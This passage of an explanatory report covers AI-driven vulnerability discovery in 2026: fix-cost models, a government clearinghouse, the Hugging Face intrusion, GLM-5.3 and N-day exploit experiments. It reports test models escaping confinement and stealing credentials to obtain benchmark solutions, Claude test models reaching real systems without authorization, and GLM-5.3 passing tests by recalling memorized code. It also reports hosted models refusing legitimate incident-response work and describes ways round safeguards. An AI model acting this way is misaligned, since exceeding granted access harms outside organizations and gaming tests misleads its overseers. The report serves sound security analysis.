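- C(T) is the cost of ranking, disclosing and reviewing the flaws and shipping the fixes.

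If N is the number of reports and π the share that describe genuine flaws, the cost of each accepted fix is

(C(G) + C(V) + C(R) + C(T)) / (N × π).

This leaves out C(I), which applies only when someone has to prove the harm. Dividing by the number of genuine flaws accounts for the money spent checking false reports. In the earlier Firefox search, Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw, assuming each report takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. For comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings, or at most about $400 to $800 per finding before checking.

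Suppose a team receives 100 reports and 20 are real. Generating the reports costs $10,000, checking them $15,000, writing the fixes $24,000, and reviewing and shipping them $18,000, so each fix costs $3,350. If the model were free, each fix would still cost $2,850, because the rest of the money pays for people's time. AI can save some of that time by testing its own reports or drafting patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a change is safe. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The fund gives out Claude credits, so it can't pay volunteers for their time.

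The cost model doesn't include time, so it can't show how long users wait for a fix. Suppose AI finds 500 real flaws a month in a company's software, and its engineers can fix 200. After five months, 1,500 flaws are still open. If the engineers work in order of arrival, a flaw reported then will wait seven and a half months, and every flaw reported after the second month will miss a 90-day deadline. A better model that found 1,000 flaws a month would leave 4,000 open after five months, because the engineers would still fix only 200 a month. They could reduce the danger by fixing critical flaws first. If 50 of each month's 500 flaws are critical, they have time to fix all 50.

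An unfixed flaw does no harm while no attacker knows about it. The risk grows when attackers get similar models, and they don't need to search as widely as defenders. Withers (2025) warned in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that the most capable AI needs more and more computing power to run. Defenders may not be able to afford it for everything they own, but an attacker can choose a small part to search. At $20,000 per program, a defender would pay $20 million to search 1,000 programs, while an attacker could search just one for $20,000.

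Mozilla's optimism depends on searches becoming so cheap that this difference stops mattering. Defenders can also share the cost of searching. When a software maker finds and fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. An organization that runs software written only for itself has no one to share that cost with.

### The White House clearinghouse

The US government has tried to organize this sharing through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse follows from an executive order of June 2, 2026, and is meant to reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders which repairs matter most. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch to July 14. The officials in charge include the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the heads of the National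 Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

AI developers and companies that run critical infrastructure can choose to take part. They coordinate their scans and submit the flaws they find. The clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which are most urgent and works on fixes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle discloses the flaws through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. In the cost model, the clearinghouse would mainly lower the costs of generating, checking and ranking reports.

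The Record reported that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws at its launch, but officials were still building a way to pass them on without leaks. It also relied on a 2015 law that was due to expire in September, and a senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Legal risk may also discourage companies from taking part. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that banks that report flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits.

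Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. With that help, the invented company would fix its 50 critical flaws every month, but its backlog would still grow by 300 flaws a month until it found more engineers or a faster way to write and review patches.

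## The Hugging Face intrusion: defenders blocked by safeguards

Defenders also need AI after an attacker has broken in, when they can't wait for a developer to approve them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company whose website distributes AI models and datasets, had to investigate an intrusion quickly. The hosted models it tried first refused much of the work. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing.

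### The intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find flaws in software and write exploits for them. OpenAI (2026) ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it had weakened their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to steal them.

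Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the attack to July 9–13. Several security tools had raised alerts by then, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the tools gave them too low a priority. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually connected them, and the security team cut off the intruder's network access. The attacking models had taken several of the company's credentials, such as access keys, and opened five datasets that appeared to hold test solutions. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models the public downloads.

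When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know whose models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out after it asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

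### Analyzing the attack

The security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed and some of which were decoys. The team needed to know what had happened and in what order, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions had done damage. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first gave this work to hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and pieces of exploits.

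Hugging Face didn't name these models at first, but its later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

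That estimate compares AI analysis with the usual way of working, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that had agreed to help. The time saved is therefore a benefit of using AI, and open weights mattered because they made AI available when the hosted models refused. Some news reports also credited GLM-5.2 with detecting or stopping the attack, but in its disclosure the company credited the model only with the analysis.

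The intruder had disguised much of its data, and noze reports that a simple search of the log found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. GLM-5.2 also helped the team decode the data and recover four times as many.

Finding the stolen credentials quickly matters because each one works until somebody cancels it. The exposure formula applies here if A is the time of the theft and D(i) is the time the company cancels credential i. If an intruder steals 50 credentials, the total exposure is 300 credential-hours when the company cancels them after six hours and 3,600 when it takes three days. A company could cancel all its credentials without waiting for the analysis, but that can interrupt its own services. Hugging Face canceled the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

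Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the log, which contained some of the stolen credentials, to another company's machines. If it had used one of OpenAI's hosted models, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that a company under attack can't risk a provider flagging its account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

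### Why the filter could not tell

Suppose someone pastes a scrambled command into a chat and asks what it does. A responder needs the answer to learn what an intruder took. A criminal who has copied someone else's attack might need the same answer to make it work. Probability theory shows why reading the request more carefully may not help:

odds of a defender after reading = odds before reading × P(request if defender) / P(request if attacker)

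If both kinds of user are equally likely to send the request, the fraction is 1 and the filter can't use the text to tell them apart. The rest of the conversation may contain clues, but attackers can fake them. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defense work.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 identical requests of this kind, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. Refusing them stops the 10 attackers but also blocks the 990 defenders. That may still be the right choice if one successful attack does enough damage.

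Information about users can help the provider decide whom to answer. If 700 of the 990 defenders have proved who they are, the provider can answer them and refuse everyone else. As long as no attacker gets hold of a verified account, this still stops all 10 attackers but now blocks only 290 defenders. Useful evidence includes the user's identity and employer, the account's history, and proof that the user has permission to investigate the system.

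Providers knew about the problem before July. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of a user asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step in a repair or an attack. It acknowledged that restrictions had long caused trouble for good-faith users. In June, Anthropic said that building cybersecurity safeguards that are both strong and precise was a major challenge.

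There were also signs that Fable 5's filters would get in the way of incident response. CSO reported in June that Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had tried routine investigation tasks on Fable 5. The system passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But most people don't use Fable 5 for security work. If security work accounts for less than 5 percent of sessions, the filters could divert all of it and the figure would still be true.

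### Does the incident favor open weights?

Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders vet a capable model and have it ready to run locally before an attack. Delangue went further on social media, writing that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". The company's business depends on open models, and Delangue had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. An open letter that July also used the incident to argue for open weights.

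David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is an argument about marginal risk. If an attacker can download a model that does the job, a hosted model's refusal prevents little harm but still delays defenders. The argument is strong for decoding a log, which GLM-5.2 could do. It doesn't cover tasks that only the best hosted models can do, and the number of such tasks depends on how far open-weight models lag.

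The source of the attack weakens the case for relying on closed weights, because keeping weights private doesn't protect outsiders from what a developer's models do during testing. The models used in the attack belonged to a closed laboratory, and the public had never had access to the prototype. When Hugging Face first described the incident, it supposed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of the incident and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

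But neither case shows that private weights fail to stop criminals, because no criminal was involved. OpenAI still controlled the prototype after the attack, so it could deactivate and encrypt it and bar its researchers from using it. It could not have done this if the weights had been released. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models involved in the attack, and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the same kind of safeguard later blocked the investigation. That is a reason to protect tests better as well as to make safeguards for customers more precise.

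Verified access might have worked just as well for Hugging Face as an open-weight model if the company had arranged it beforehand. By May, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI's program for vetted security professionals covered malware analysis. Anthropic had a program that reduced the safeguards on Opus. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the attack. Even with earlier access, a model with reduced safeguards might have refused to analyze parts of the log, and Hugging Face would still have had to send the credentials outside the company.

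Verified users also still depend on the provider, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed. Another drawback is that AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Open-weight models present a different barrier, the hardware needed to run them. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores each parameter in about a quarter of the space, reducing the total to roughly 400 gigabytes. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether smaller companies could manage without an expensive server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines would be enough.

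If that is right, many medium-sized companies could afford the hardware, but they would still need someone who can set up the model and check its conclusions during an attack. Hugging Face employs people who work with such models every day, while a small hospital would probably have to hire a security firm that keeps a model ready. Delangue argued that open source puts these capabilities in everyone's hands, "not just the biggest companies", but an organization that can download a model still needs hardware and expertise to use it.

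The model was Chinese, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone could exploit later. But a ban on such models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Running a model locally reduces the risk of data leaking to its developer but doesn't ensure that the model's analysis is honest or correct, so defenders have to vet the model before an emergency.

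### What the providers changed

When CNA asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI referred it to a statement saying that Hugging Face had been added to OpenAI's trusted access program. Anthropic did not immediately comment. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, thought American developers should give different users different levels of access instead of removing their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved toward this approach in August.

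On August 10 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its program for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI offers approved defenders two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue gives access to general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorized defensive work. It covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software.
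- Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

OpenAI also addressed the cause of the attack by tightening the controls on its research systems and promising stronger protections during tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold.

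On August 21 Anthropic said it would expand its verification program. Vetted defenders would be blocked less often on Opus and Sonnet, and would later get access to Mythos-class models for some defensive tasks. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into the incident-response products their customers already use. As with Claude Security, the customer would receive only a result, such as a security alert. This approach reduces the need to judge each user's intentions, but the data still has to go to a model the customer doesn't control.

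SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to plan their investigation tools around possible refusals. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman recommends getting a team approved for Daybreak Blue and practicing with it in advance. As OpenAI's president, Brockman has an interest in defenders using hosted models, as Delangue has in their using local ones. A company that can afford both could use the hosted model for most of its work and keep a local one for credentials and for anything the hosted model refuses. It can test what the hosted model refuses by giving both models the log of an old incident, with the credentials removed from the hosted model's copy.

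## GLM-5.3: similar hacking ability released to everyone

On August 14, 2026, a month after Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a successor that was much better at attacking. The company had trained it to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The model became so capable that Z.ai held back its weights for about two weeks of testing and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Only selected security partners could use it during that time, and afterward anyone could download it.

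Z.ai gave defenders a head start, as Anthropic had with Project Glasswing, but a much shorter one. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws Anthropic reported, so a flaw that a partner reported on the first day might not be patched until the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use the models that are best at writing exploits. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights.

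### How it compares with Mythos Preview

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview. By September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Anthropic had been warning about since April had arrived. The main test measured how often a model could build a complete exploit without human help. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). Chance alone could easily produce that difference. On a second test, the rates were 4 percent and 6 percent. Other open-weight models scored zero.

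Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past, and anyone who runs the weights can remove them altogether. Ahmed notes that the model needs a lot of computing power, but a criminal group with money could rent servers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

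The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a harder task than writing a single exploit. Each of its 13 scenarios simulates a multi-stage attack based on real incidents, in which the model has to choose a route through a network and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model newer than Mythos Preview, completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 roughly matched April's best hosted model at writing exploits, but by the fall it was well behind the best hosted models at carrying out a whole attack.

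In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorized during training played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, but this is less useful on a company's private software, which the model has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behavior in hosted models, so it makes test scores less reliable in general and does not necessarily favor GLM-5.3.

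### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best hosted models on a given kind of task. To measure it, researchers give the same tests to both, find the hosted model whose score the open-weight model matches, and compare the dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching hosted model

A model can be further behind in one area than in another. In its July report on the earlier GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In overall ability it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

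*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate draws on two kinds of test, which gave different results. On 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. AISI also runs long simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job.

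Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines cyber results into an index. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best hosted models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had instead measured how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's result as 5.7 months.

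| Estimate | Model | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| The Straits Times on CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's evaluations | About 4 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of task | 5.7 |

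Part of the disagreement may come from the date used to measure the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with hosted models from six to seven months ago. Counting back from October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. The lag also grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just before a release will be longer than one made just after it.

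How well a model performs also depends on how many tokens it can use. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks of more than ten hours with ten million. A tester who gives every model a small budget may rank them differently from an attacker who pays for a large one.

Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With a lag of five or six months, open-weight models can therefore manage tasks only about half as long as the best hosted models can.

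Defenders can use the lag to prepare. AISI warned in its July estimate that it could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched that jump on Anthropic's exploit tests less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had expected competitors to need 6 to 12 months. By November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no patch.

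### Cost, and the missing defenders

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in these attacks, so many of its attempts would be wasted. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so someone who only needs easy tasks done thousands of times has little reason to pay for a better model.

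AISI didn't buy access to the open-weight models from their developers, so real costs may differ. Defenders can also save money by using these models to scan their own code.

The simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an intruder who tries hundreds of ways in may be locked out after the tenth. This could matter a great deal for AI attackers, because the ones that security agencies have seen so far produce a lot of detectable activity.

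### The attacks of fall 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using free software, such as Artex, that lets an AI model search a system for weaknesses and act on what it finds. Security teams had built these tools to test their own defenses. In one incident, attackers compromised the European Commission. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

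Breaches appear to have risen sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven reports to about 52. AI use is suspected in many of these cases. The number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, since a breach at one supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

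A series of critical flaws in widely used software also came to light in October, which some people online called "Black October". Two of them were in a programming language that about 70 percent of websites depend on, and could in theory let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that people discovered the flaws with AI's help, and that governments and companies were working on urgent updates. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

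By then, even some attackers had more work than they could handle. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* relays a Reuters report that an American company contacted the hackers who had attacked it to give in to their demands, and they asked it to wait until they had capacity.

One figure seems to point the other way. VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

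- 1.4% of 50,000 flaws = 700 exploited flaws
- 1.4% of 100,000 flaws = 1,400 exploited flaws

A constant share therefore means that security teams have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, even though attackers are no more likely than before to exploit any single flaw. Attackers have kept pace with the growth in recorded flaws. If AI had only found 50,000 obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share would have dropped to 0.7 percent. The real share for 2026 may be higher, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws.

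VulnCheck's figure also leaves out most of what the NCSC described. The attacks in its warning relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak connections between programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* notes that the tools were not using new flaws or even known, unpatched ones. A company that leaves a default password in place is exposed from the day it installs the system, and no patch from the maker will protect it. AI shortens the time before somebody notices such a weakness, and the NCSC said that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

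### Did GLM-5.3 cause the rise?

Z.ai released the weights around the end of August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. This timing is consistent with the release contributing to the rise, but several other things changed at about the same time.

Artex and a similar tool, Cairn, also became available in 2026, and anyone can download them for free. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the attacks increased as these tools emerged. The tools need a model, but it doesn't have to be GLM-5.3. The NCSC blamed "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illegally sell access to hosted models, so some of the attackers may never have used an open-weight model.

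Other capable open-weight models were already available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as comparable American models. The weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, were due to be released at the end of July. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

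This kind of attack also doesn't fit well with what is new about GLM-5.3. The model's main advance was in writing exploits, but trying a list of common passwords doesn't require one, and an older or weaker model could do it. The October flaws are different because people found them with AI and then worked on fixes, as defenders should. An increase in recorded flaws can mean that defenders, as well as attackers, are searching more.

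Investigators can't determine the effect of the release from monthly attack totals alone. They would also need to know which model each attacker used and what that attacker would have done without GLM-5.3. Suppose attacks rose from 100 a month to 300, and 150 of the 300 used GLM-5.3. If 120 of those 150 would otherwise have been carried out with another model, the release added only 30 attacks, or 15 percent of the increase. If none of the 150 would have happened without GLM-5.3, the release added all of them, or 75 percent of the increase.

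Official statistics can't settle the question yet either. The NCSC's annual review counted 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, but ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives the period as September 2025 to August 2026, which ends almost exactly when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Next year's review will cover the period after the release, though the NCSC will still have to separate the effects of GLM-5.3 from those of everything else that arrived in the fall.

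Even so, GLM-5.3 probably contributed something. Nobody can switch the model off or ban its users, which suits an attacker who wants to run the same search against thousands of targets. The evidence so far isn't enough to determine how much it contributed.

### An acceleration or a catastrophe?

Before the worst of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the danger of open weights had been exaggerated. If the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. GLM-5.3 was the test case. It had roughly the ability that people had feared, and its weights had been public for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought the prediction that open-weight models would cripple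 the internet was about to be proved wrong.

Even if September was calm, that could just as well mean that the defenders' head start had helped. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, they had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work was done. A month is also a short time for new attacks to be built, used, noticed and made public.

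At the end of October, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert still largely stands by the argument, but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Lambert now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. The chaos had so far been confined to organizations that run large digital products, though Lambert accepts that this could change. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, using as an example Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, which *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes. A criminal with a working browser exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

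In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, while accepting that defenders can benefit too. This is compatible with Lambert's claim, which is about how much damage attackers have done rather than what they are able to do. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights because it sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, but CAISI's finding that the model was the strongest of its kind supports the technical part of Anthropic's case.

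The main disagreement is over severity. In April Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. Events by early December were closer to Lambert's acceleration than to Wiblin's disaster. Attackers had broken into government bodies and disrupted organizations in many sectors, but the NCSC still believed that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

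That may change. On December 1 the NCSC published a post about the continuing progress of the most advanced models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open-weight models keep trailing those models by four to seven months, attackers will have the same abilities by the middle of 2027. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

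### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defense. On the day it announced the model, it opened a website listing flaws that its GLM models had found. It claimed more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in the core of Linux and others in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The severity ratings are Z.ai's own, and maintainers had judged Claude's findings much less severe than Claude did, so the number of serious flaws may be lower than Z.ai claimed.

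Z.ai made these discoveries before it released GLM-5.3's weights. It could have kept searching for and reporting flaws while keeping the model to itself, as Anthropic did, so the discoveries support using AI to find flaws more than they support publishing the model. Publishing it lets other people search too. A software company that didn't qualify for Project Glasswing can now scan its code on its own machines with a model about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A news article reposted by traeai said the model could be a gift to companies that want a cheaper way to look for hidden bugs.

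It is as hard to establish how many organizations have used GLM-5.3 in this way as it is to establish how many criminals have. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. A company that lets a model change its live systems has to deal with the model's mistakes, whereas an attacker can let one run unsupervised and ignore its failures.

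For now, the attackers' carelessness also helps defenders, because the tools are noisy enough to detect. The NCSC recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, to raise an alarm and slow the model down. It also advises organizations to take services off the open internet where they can and to limit how many requests an account can make. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, and a small organization can adopt some of them without running any AI.

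Faster patching is harder to do safely. In November, outages hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. TechRadar reports that the more likely cause was organizations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks, rather than the attacks themselves, which many people blamed.

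## Firefox: public fixes turned into attacks before users updated

Organizations rush to install updates because a security fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The flaw still exists on every computer whose owner hasn't updated. Security researchers call this an N-day, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public.

The patch gap is often longer for open-source software. Microsoft publishes a Windows fix and the update that contains it at the same time. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix usually appears in the source code first, and users can't install it until Mozilla has tested it and released the next version. Mozilla tries to make the fixes less noticeable by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also keeps the detailed bug reports private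 until most users have updated, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026).

These precautions worked reasonably well while experts needed weeks to turn a fix into an attack. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases as a baseline for measuring how much AI speeds up exploit development.

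### Anthropic's experiment

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took 18 security fixes from Firefox 148 and 149, released in February and March 2026. They chose fixes to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, because real attacks on browsers most often start there. Each model got the public code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and couldn't see Mozilla's private bug report.

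The model's first task was to make the old version crash without crashing the new one, which proves that it has found the right flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for two of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes and had produced 13 within 40 minutes. When the researchers repeated the task 50 times for each fix, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven fixes and Opus 4.8 on one.

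A crash does little harm by itself, so the researchers asked the models for working exploits. To count, an exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript should never reach. Mythos Preview produced eight in about 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 produced two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour. If the model had started when Mozilla published the corresponding fix, it would have finished 18 days before users could install the patched browser.

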